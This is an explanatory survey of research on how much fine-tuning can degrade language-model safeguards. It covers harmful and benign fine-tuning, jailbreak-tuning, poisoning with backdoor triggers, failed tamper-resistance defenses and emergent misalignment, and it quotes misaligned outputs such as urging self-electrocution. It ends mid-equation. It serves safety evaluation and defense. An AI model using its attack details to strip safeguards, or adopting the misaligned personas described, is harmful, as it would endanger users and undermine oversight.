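# Bounding the worst-case behavioral damage a fine-tuning dataset could cause

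## What does it mean to bound the damage a fine-tuning dataset can do?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its parameters (also called weights), billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the network on text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A company might fine-tune a general model on its customer-service transcripts so that it gets the tone and product names right. Fine-tuning on other data can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests, or teach it harmful skills. A developer about to release a model would like to know how harmful fine-tuning could make it, and whether anyone can put a limit on that harm in advance.

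### Fine-tuning, safeguards and access

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. The trainer supplies prompts paired with responses, and training adjusts the parameters to make those responses more probable. OpenAI's documentation page *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the product as a customized model that more reliably gives the customer's preferred style and content. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies prompts and a rule for scoring answers. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The "dataset" here includes the scoring rule.

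Neither method has to change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, P and Q, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + PQ. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while P and Q at rank 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well safeguards survive alteration, lists LoRA among the methods that have made tampering easy.

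A safeguard is a trained behavior meant to prevent harm, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that produce this behavior, and nothing in the training procedure protects them.

Who can change a model's parameters depends on how the model is released. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot see or stop this. With a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights. The customer uploads data, and the provider runs the training and can screen the data or test the result. OpenAI's service offers imitation, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning, but the company is winding it down. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.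 Other services continue, including Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines.

### The formal statement

Stated as mathematics, the problem is to

**maximize H(A(θ₀, D)) over all datasets D in S, subject to U(A(θ₀, D)) ≥ (1 − δ) · U(θ₀).**

Here θ₀ denotes the released model's parameters, D is a fine-tuning dataset, and S is the admissible set of all datasets the attacker or user could supply. The training procedure A takes the starting parameters and a dataset and returns new parameters. H is the resulting model's harm score, U measures its general ability, and δ is the share of that ability it may lose. The maximum is the worst-case damage. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, pose the problem of corrupted training data in nearly the same form, but without the utility constraint.

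Each symbol requires a choice, starting with H, because a bound on H limits only the harm that H measures. StrongREJECT, a common scoring tool, gives each pair of prompt and response a score from 0 to 1 based on how far the response complies and how specific and convincing it is. Expected harm is the average of such scores over test prompts and over the randomness in the model's answers. A model that complies fully with one dangerous request in twenty and refuses the rest averages only 0.05. Because an average can obscure such failures, *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) also reports the upper tail of the harm scores across prompts.

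The training procedure A matters as much as the data. *Token Buncher* (2025) compares imitation and reinforcement learning on the same harmful dataset, and finds that reinforcement learning makes models more willing to answer malicious queries. With imitation, high learning rates (large steps in each parameter update) removed the safeguards but badly damaged the model's abilities, while low rates preserved both. A fine-tuning service can fix or at least restrict A. With open weights, the attacker also chooses the learning rate and optimizer, which *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) calls the stronger threat. So for an open-weight release, the maximum has to be taken over training procedures as well as datasets.

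Bounding the worst case requires a limit on the attacker's resources. An attacker with unlimited data and computing power could overwrite θ₀ completely and build a new model, and the result would tell us nothing about the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit by describing an adversary who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data, and has a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. That limit is debatable, and the worst case depends on where it is set. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks how the loss of safeguards varies across the full range of an attacker's time, data or effort, and describes the shape and limits of that curve as poorly understood.

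The utility constraint is needed because training can inflate a model's harm score by making it agree to everything, even if it can no longer do anything well. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model loses at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They rightly concede that a successful attack may not always have to meet this requirement, since someone who wants a model for a single harmful task may not care about its other abilities. A constraint that is too strict excludes such attacks and therefore understates the danger.

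### Three admissible sets

Much confusion about "worst-case" fine-tuning comes from leaving S unstated. Three versions recur, and they call for different evidence.

Under full control, the attacker writes the entire dataset, so S contains every dataset up to some size. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this control. A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service does too, except that the provider's content filter removes some datasets from S. Attackers can still craft data that passes the filter and produces harmful behavior.

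Under partial control, an honest party assembles a dataset and an attacker adds or alters a few examples, known as poisoned examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines S as the set of every dataset D′ for which |D △ D′| ≤ r, where D is the honest dataset and D △ D′ contains the examples that appear in only one of the two. Replacing one example therefore uses two units of r, one for the removal and one for the addition. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) lets the attacker add a fixed fraction of new examples but not change the old ones. These details determine whether two published guarantees are comparable. An attacker with partial control can also plant backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

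The last version involves no attacker. A user picks data in good faith to improve the model at some ordinary task, and the safeguards weaken as a side effect. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering. Its admissible set is the hardest to define because it depends on what data people are likely to choose, not on what they could choose. Thinking Machines lists as open the related question of whether broad behavioral changes from narrow training require deliberately hostile data or could also result from ordinary fine-tuning.

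For a given size limit and training procedure, an attacker with full control of the dataset could choose any dataset that might arise from poisoned examples or an honest accident. An upper bound on the damage under full control therefore also covers those two cases. If an innocent dataset breaks a safeguard, an attacker can use that dataset too. But a model that withstands a few poisoned examples may still be unsafe to release openly.

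### Willingness and ability

Fine-tuning can do damage by making a model willing or able to do harm. Wallace and colleagues build their threat model around this distinction. Anti-refusal training makes a model comply with requests it would have refused. Domain-specific capability training makes it better at tasks in areas such as biology or hacking, whether or not it refused them before.

It is easy to mistake a released model's refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge. The released version of gpt-oss, the OpenAI open-weight model that Wallace and colleagues studied, scored 0.0 on one of their biology tests because it refused to answer, so the score doesn't measure how much biology it knows.

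The two kinds of damage also have different limits. Anti-refusal training can do no further damage once the model refuses nothing, so the damage is limited to what the model can already do. The damage from added ability is limited only by the attacker's data, skill and money, and by the model's size.

A developer can suppress an ability without removing it from the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied "unlearning" methods, meant to erase hazardous biological knowledge, to a model with eight billion parameters. The original model answered 70% of a multiple-choice test on that knowledge correctly. One of the methods lowered its score to 24%, about what guessing would give, and the most effective tampering attack brought it back to 71%. Sixteen or fewer steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the leading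 methods. That is far too few to teach a model biology from nothing, so the knowledge was very probably in the weights all along. Fine-tuning can therefore show that an ability was only suppressed. Failing to bring an ability back is weaker evidence that it was removed, because a better attempt might have succeeded.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose a researcher trains on a dataset in S and measures a harm score of 0.62 in a model that still meets the utility constraint. The maximum over S is then at least 0.62, apart from measurement error, so a single successful attack is enough to give a lower bound. An upper bound, or certificate, requires a proof that the maximum is at most some number, and that proof has to cover every dataset in S, including those nobody has thought of.

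Suppose a team has tried 40 datasets and the worst produced a harm score of 0.62. The only upper bound the team can prove is 1.0, the highest possible score. If the safety policy requires harm to stay below 0.5, the model has already failed. If the limit is 0.8, the result is undecided, because the true maximum could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.0. A dataset that scored 0.85 would show that the model fails, and a proof that no dataset in S exceeds 0.75 would show that it passes. Another 400 datasets with scores below 0.62 would not narrow the range. They might reasonably make the team more confident that the model meets the limit, but how much more depends on how well the team searched.

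A failed attack does not show that a model is robust, because a different attack might succeed. People often assume otherwise, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) devotes a passage to the mistake. Steinhardt and colleagues made the same point about defenses against poisoned data. The space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense that stops the known ones may still fail against a new one.

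They computed both ends of the range for a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, protected by an idealized filter that discards outlying training examples. With poisoned data amounting to 30% of the clean set, none of the attacks they considered pushed the error rate above 4%, and their certificate gave an upper bound of 7%. The certificate is approximate and depends on assumptions about how well the training data represent the test data and how little the filter disturbs the clean examples. The range from 4% to 7% is narrow enough to act on, while a range from 0.62 to 1.0 is often too wide.

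An upper bound can also be correct but useless. Sosnin and colleagues call a method sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it confirms every property that is true. Most practical certificates are sound but incomplete, so a proven ceiling of 0.9 may be loose, with no dataset actually reaching 0.9.

### The analogy with altered inputs

Researchers in a neighboring field, certified robustness, can already prove statements about every possible alteration. In that field, the model stays fixed and the attacker alters its input, for instance by slightly changing the pixels of a photograph. A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same for every alteration up to a given size.

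One way to get such a guarantee is to use a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K · d. Suppose a classifier labels an image "yes" when its output is positive. If the output for some image is 2 and K is 4, no alteration smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can change the label to "no", so there is no need to check individual attacks below that size.

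This has worked on fairly large networks and datasets. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a different method, based on adding random noise, to reach 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for alterations of size below 0.5. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extended Lipschitz certificates to networks with one to two billion parameters, but they had to design the networks to make the proof possible. Their largest network was correct and provably stable on 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and a version trained for radius 1 reached 22.4%. For exact verification of ordinary networks, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the main optimization methods can handle at most a few thousand artificial neurons,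 far fewer than networks in everyday use have.

Bounding the effect of altered training data is harder, because the model no longer stays fixed. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, from a small batch of examples. A poisoned example changes the gradient in the step that uses it. This changes the parameters, which in turn changes the gradients computed from clean examples in every later step. A proof has to account for these changes over the whole training run. Sosnin and colleagues do this by computing, after each step, a region that contains every set of parameters that any admissible dataset could have produced. The worst harm score anywhere in the final region is an upper bound on the worst-case damage.

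The regions grow quickly. In a toy problem with 128 training examples, a model of 10 parameters and an attacker who may flip one label, Sosnin and colleagues first tracked a separate interval for each parameter. This took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a combined width of 339.7. An exact treatment of the entire training run took 54 minutes and cut the width to 15.3. They checked the answer by trying every case, which is feasible for one flip among 128 labels but not for ten flips among 1,000, where there are about 2.6 × 10²³ cases.

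Deciding what to certify is harder for language models. Most changes to a long response are harmless rewordings, so proving that nothing changes is stricter than necessary. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish that property from a more useful one, that a specified harmful output cannot appear. Their certificates for generated text cover both properties when an attacker controls a few examples.

The analogy to robustness certificates is weakest when the attacker controls the whole dataset. A robustness certificate starts from an honest input and measures how far the attacker may move from it, and certificates for training data start from an honest dataset in the same way. If the attacker writes all the data, there is no honest dataset to measure from. The defender can then only limit how far training can move the parameters, which is the size of each step times the number of steps. A fine-tuning service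 can cap both, but with open weights the attacker chooses them.

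## How far do safeguards fall when the attacker chooses all the data?

Researchers have known since 2023 that an attacker who controls all the data needs very little of it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers train through its fine-tuning service. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that received a 5.

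They also tried two other kinds of training data. One was ten examples with no harmful content, designed to make the model more obedient. The other was instruction data of the kind honest users train on: the text datasets Alpaca and Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images. The starting rates differ slightly between rows because each dataset had its own system prompt.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
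|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples without harmful content (worst run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples caused nearly all the damage, and using a hundred raised the rate of harmful responses by only three more percentage points. The ten-example job cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2, a ten-example job took five parameter updates, whereas developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

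None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had learned something more general than the examples. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, suggests that fine-tuning removed the safeguards and exposed undesirable behavior that was already there, without adding any. That seems right, since five updates could hardly teach a model much.

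A provider that runs the training can reduce the harm somewhat by adding safety examples. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of proper refusals into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than twelve times the original model's rate. Testing the finished model can miss almost all of the damage if the model has a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained one such version, and its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the plain test instructions and 63.3% when the trigger was present.

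### Newer models and stronger attacks

By 2025 some providers were screening customers' training data. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune, among them GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards, and jailbreak-tuning combines jailbreaks with fine-tuning. The most effective variety, competing objectives, brought every model close to the maximum StrongREJECT score, despite screening by OpenAI and Anthropic's cloud host. Newer models were no more resistant, and in several cases they seemed more vulnerable.

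For bounding the damage, the comparison between attacks matters more than the top score. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on plain harmful data produced a score of about 0.35, while competing-objectives attacks generally reached 0.8 or more. A developer who had tried only the obvious attack would have set the lower bound at less than half of what was achievable, and could not have detected the error from that result. The quantity of harmful data mattered less. Murphy and colleagues found that as few as ten harmful examples could remove refusals almost entirely in two open-weight, eight-billion-parameter models.

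Larger open-weight models have proved no more resistant. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that a variant of jailbreak-tuning stripped the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and preserved the quality of its answers. In April 2026 Yong and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight model. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they used under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work to cut its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%, and the model kept nearly all of its abilities. Reinforcement learning can remove safeguards with even less data. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites one such attack that needed only a single prompt, with no example answer, and left the model's usefulness intact.

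### Ordinary data

Ordinary data does less damage, and the results are less consistent. Qi and colleagues saw harm rise with every ordinary dataset they tried, and rise further with more aggressive training. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that previously studied harmless datasets had a comparatively modest effect on newer Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) documents the problem in models that take sound as input.

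Ordinary training sometimes makes a model safer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a 2026 study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks and tested each on 1,840 unsafe prompts. After training on school mathematics, the share of responses that an automated judge rated harmful rose from 9.4% to 11.2% for the smallest Llama model and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for Qwen3-4B. Whether a model became safer could also depend on the test. After the mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than before on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

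In their runs, harm generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then receded. A test of only the finished model can therefore miss the most harmful version, which an attacker could keep by stopping training early. *TamperTest*, a 2026 testing framework, addresses this by monitoring the model throughout fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues had warned that attackers might look for datasets of harmless examples that do unusual damage. Wang and colleagues have since built one with no explicitly harmful requests or answers, and it substantially weakened the safeguards of all three models they tried. In a preliminary experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they compared two harmless datasets with nearly identical content. The model answered 5% of harmful test prompts without a refusal after training on one, and 69% after training on the other. They ran each version only once, but a gap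 of that size is unlikely to be chance. A filter that checks individual examples for harm would find little to flag in these datasets.

When an honest user fine-tunes a model on ordinary data, the model usually refuses somewhat less often and occasionally more often. An attacker who picks from the same harmless-looking material can reduce refusals several times as much.

### A search across 21 models

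These studies used different attacks, training settings and scoring, so it is hard to compare how well their models resist tampering. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on many models. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The set includes base models, which are trained to predict text but have little or no training as assistants, and models with that further training. It also includes five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

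They ran nine attacks on each model:

- harmful fine-tuning of all the parameters
- harmful fine-tuning with LoRA
- harmful fine-tuning in another language
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, called backdoor, style modulation and competing objectives
- an "embedding attack", which alters the model's internal representation of a prompt and leaves its weights alone
- harmless fine-tuning of all the parameters
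- harmless fine-tuning with LoRA

For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different training settings, using an optimization program that chose later settings based on earlier results. They discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score and kept the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. The exception was the embedding attack, which they ran with one fixed configuration because it took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. Across the 21 models, the other eight attacks required 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 trials.

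This search was large, but it mostly varied the training procedure A. Each attack used its own fixed dataset, so the search covered only a few points in the admissible set S. The scores are still sound lower bounds, since a better dataset could only raise them, and there is some evidence that one would. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, giving a LoRA attack about 47 times as much harmful data raised its best score from around 0.63 to around 0.7, although the extra data may also have reduced the model's ability further.

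Every one of the 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. For the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, the worst scores ran from 0.86 to 0.90. The average scores for the harmful fine-tuning attacks were close together:

| Attack | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, all parameters | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.81 |
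| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in another language | 0.76 |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | 0.76 |

Competing objectives was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only that attack would have missed the worst case on the other seven, though the averages are so close that the error would often have been small. The wide gap that Murphy and colleagues saw in GPT-4o between plain harmful data and jailbreak-tuning mostly disappears here. One likely reason is that Murphy and colleagues had to hide a little harmful data among a lot of harmless data to get past the providers' screening, while Hossain and colleagues trained on harmful data alone, as anyone with the weights can. The choice of attack matters less when the attacker doesn't have to dilute the harmful data. The embedding attack was noticeably milder on the 7–8 billion parameter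 models.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harm scores, with little loss of ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two attacks that used harmless data averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious ones. The 0.35 probably overstates what an honest user should expect, because the search selected the settings that made harmless data do the most harm. An honest user would choose settings that improve performance on their task.

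A lower score after tampering does not necessarily mean that a model refuses more often. Under malicious attack, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the smallest base model in its family, averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). Most of the gap arose because the smaller model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Training as an assistant had no consistent effect on scores after tampering, which were lower than the base models' scores in the Qwen3 family and higher in the Llama family. At eight billion parameters, the trained Llama model refused as often as its base version but gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. At one billion, the trained model also gave more specific answers, and it refused less often than its base version (12% of the time against 20%).

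The exact scores above also depend on the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini applying a rubric. When Hossain and colleagues scored the same responses with a smaller model trained for the purpose, the malicious average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 0.85 to 0.76. The broad patterns held, but a gap of a few hundredths between models or attacks is weak evidence of a real difference.

Eight billion parameters is small by current standards, so Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on larger models, with 30 trials per attack. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter models in the same families. Of the larger models, they tried the competing-objectives attack only on Qwen3-32B, which reached 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the smaller Qwen model. Two models and two attacks are too few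 to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that size protects a model. The Kimi K2.5 result suggests the same for a far more capable model.

### Why an attack must leave the model capable

The 10% limit on lost ability changes the results considerably. Qwen3-8B started at 59% on MMLU-Pro, so an attack had to leave it with at least about 53%. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and looked for the highest harm score under full harmful fine-tuning, the resulting model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, not far above guessing on questions with up to ten answer choices. It complied with harmful requests, and StrongREJECT rated its answers as harmful, but there is little reason to think it could give anyone competent help, so its high harm score did not show that it would be useful to an attacker.

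StrongREJECT allows this because it never checks whether an answer is correct. A confident and detailed piece of nonsense can score well.

Automated judges can also mistake meaningless replies for unsafe ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and some of those models answered nearly every prompt, including the unsafe ones, with a single letter or word. The judge labeled many of these replies unsafe. For Qwen3-4B trained on multiple-choice science questions, the measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, while accuracy on the science questions rose from 78% to 87%. A model's multiple-choice score can therefore improve while it loses its ability to write an answer. They recommend always measuring the coherence of responses to safety prompts, which would help anyone who relies on MMLU-Pro alone.

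Hossain and colleagues checked how well MMLU-Pro stands in for ability by comparing it with other tests across 48 combinations of model and attack. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one coding test fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. But MMLU-Pro scores showed no correlation with scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research, one of the areas where developers worry most about misuse. A model could therefore meet the MMLU-Pro limit despite having lost the skills that would make it dangerous, or fail to meet it while still having them.

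The cutoff itself is a judgment call. Relaxing it from 10% to 20% raised the harm scores further, most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

### Models trained to resist

Some developers try to train resistance to tampering into a model before release. To test such defenses, Hossain and colleagues attacked the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had published, as well as 21 defended models they made themselves by applying seven defenses to each of three models.

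Among the published versions, only TAR, which simulates attacks during safety training, made much difference to the worst case, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this gap was a formatting problem, because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter. A more forgiving grader raised its score only to 24%, so most of the loss was real. A defense that removes about half of a model's measured ability is hard to recommend, and some of the reduction in harm may reflect a weaker model. However, the TAR model also refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

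CRL, another published defense, helped against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. Under malicious attack, its average score was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's. Yet a February 2026 summary of the same project, on the FAR.AI research group's page *Saad Hossain*, had named this defense, under the name Triplet, as the strongest of its kind.

The seven defenses that Hossain and colleagues applied themselves did no better:

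| Defense | Result against full-strength attacks |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Malicious average within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | Malicious average down from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two models |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro down to 7–9% on the Llama models, malicious average still at least 0.70 |

Some of these results may understate how well the methods work. Hossain and colleagues took most of the settings from the original papers, which may have used different models. With CTRL, ordinary training on the same data ruined the model's ability just as thoroughly, so the method's central idea didn't cause the damage. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from RSN-Tune, even with its inventors' code.

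Several of the defenses were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues limited a LoRA attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned two defenses, Booster and TAR, against it. Without a defense, this attack brought both Qwen3-8B and the Llama-3-8B base model to a score of 0.56. With the tuned version of Booster, Qwen3-8B reached only 0.07 and the Llama model 0.41. A variant of TAR lowered the score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was still 0.82 or higher with every version of both defenses.

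The drop to 0.07 is impressive, but it describes a different maximization problem, with a smaller admissible set and a restricted training procedure. A fine-tuning service might be able to impose such limits, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) similarly concludes that freezing some of a model's parameters can help when there is little harmful data. The paper recommends reporting both the range in which a defense works and the dose of harmful data at which it fails. That would make claims about defenses much easier to use, since readers could compare the dose with what a given attacker can supply.

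### What a higher score would add

For open-weight models, the lower bound on lost refusals is already near the top of the scale. The undefended 7–8 billion parameter models scored 0.86 to 0.90 out of 1.0, so a perfect attack could add at most 0.14. That difference would probably not change a decision to release a model. A developer who would accept a score of 0.88 would presumably accept 0.95, and one who requires a score below 0.5 already knows that these models fail.

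Attackers can also remove safeguards without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources, leaving the weights unchanged. Others edit the weights directly to remove refusals, then publish the modified copies. In a July 2026 pilot study of terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on the copies it tested. A developer planning an open-weight release should assume that some users will have a version that refuses almost nothing.

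More precise bounds could still be useful for fine-tuning services, where the provider limits the data and the training. Scores after the weakened attacks ranged from 0.07 to 0.56, and within that range a better search or a better defense could change a decision.

For open-weight models, the uncertainty is now about how capable an attacked model is of assisting. Murphy and colleagues say this becomes the key question once every attacked model is fully willing to assist, as in their own results. Neither their experiments nor TamperBench's harm scores can measure that capability.

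## Can a dataset's effect be predicted before anyone trains on it?

A fine-tuning service can read a customer's data before training on it, but the harm visible in the data doesn't limit the harm in the resulting model. The service therefore can't rely on rejecting dangerous-looking datasets, as the harmless-looking datasets that weaken refusals already show. More surprisingly, data with a real but narrow fault can make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to the fault.

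### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The resulting model misbehaved on prompts unrelated to programming, in ways that did not appear in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity.

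*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither of two control conditions produced the effect. One used 6,000 matched examples of secure code. The other used insecure code again, but with prompts that gave a harmless educational reason for wanting it. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect. One explanation is that the model learned from what the data implied about the assistant, which in the original version gave people unsafe code without telling them. A filter that checked only the code could not have distinguished the damaging dataset from the educational one.

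Other researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice in several fields, with training that rewards cheating on harmless tasks, and with individually harmless facts that together suggest an unpleasant character. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also found the effect after reinforcement learning on reasoning models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). In "subliminal learning", the training data are just number sequences written by a misaligned model, so a reader would find nothing objectionable in them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

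### When the effect appears, and why

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and found it was worse in larger ones (a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity). Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. This helps honest users but doesn't protect against an attacker with the weights, who would keep training.

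Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure the effect more carefully. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice is bound to give more of it. If a model showed some behavior at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

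**Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).**

A Δ of 0 means no change, and a Δ of 1 means the model now always misbehaves. For example, if the misbehavior rate rises from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The models' averages over all the datasets and behaviors ranged from 0.565 (Ministral-3-14B) to 0.001 (Qwen3.8-27B), with no clear relation to model size. This need not contradict the correlation in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, because the consistent cases there were concentrated in models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero average may reflect the training method more than the model. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, and their version left a large part of Qwen3.8-27B untouched because the model has an unusual design.

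*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the pretraining text of four models, and some behaved much better as a result. All four still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three faulty datasets, and their answers were then about equally extreme.

Fine-tuning a model on data that only require it to behave badly in one domain can make it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn a narrow solution if the trainer adds a suitable penalty. Ordinary training tends to find the general solution instead, because that solution fits the training data better and is more robust to perturbation.

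Several groups describe the general solution as a persona, a character that the model can already imitate and that fine-tuning strengthens. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some direct evidence that such characters are in the model early. It reports that internal patterns linked to particular traits formed early in a model's initial training and could still steer its behavior after all its later training. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens something already in the model, measurements taken before fine-tuning might reveal which data will strengthen it, and most attempts at prediction are based on this hope.

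### Comparing gradients

The first methods were meant to predict a simpler kind of damage, the loss of refusals. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) looks for the harmless examples in a dataset that most weaken a model's refusals. Its main method estimates whether training on a harmless example z would also make the model better at producing a known harmful answer z′.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, which measures how improbable the model with parameters θ finds the answer in z. Training on z moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of that loss, to θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ), where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on the harmful example falls by approximately

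**ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η · ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩.**

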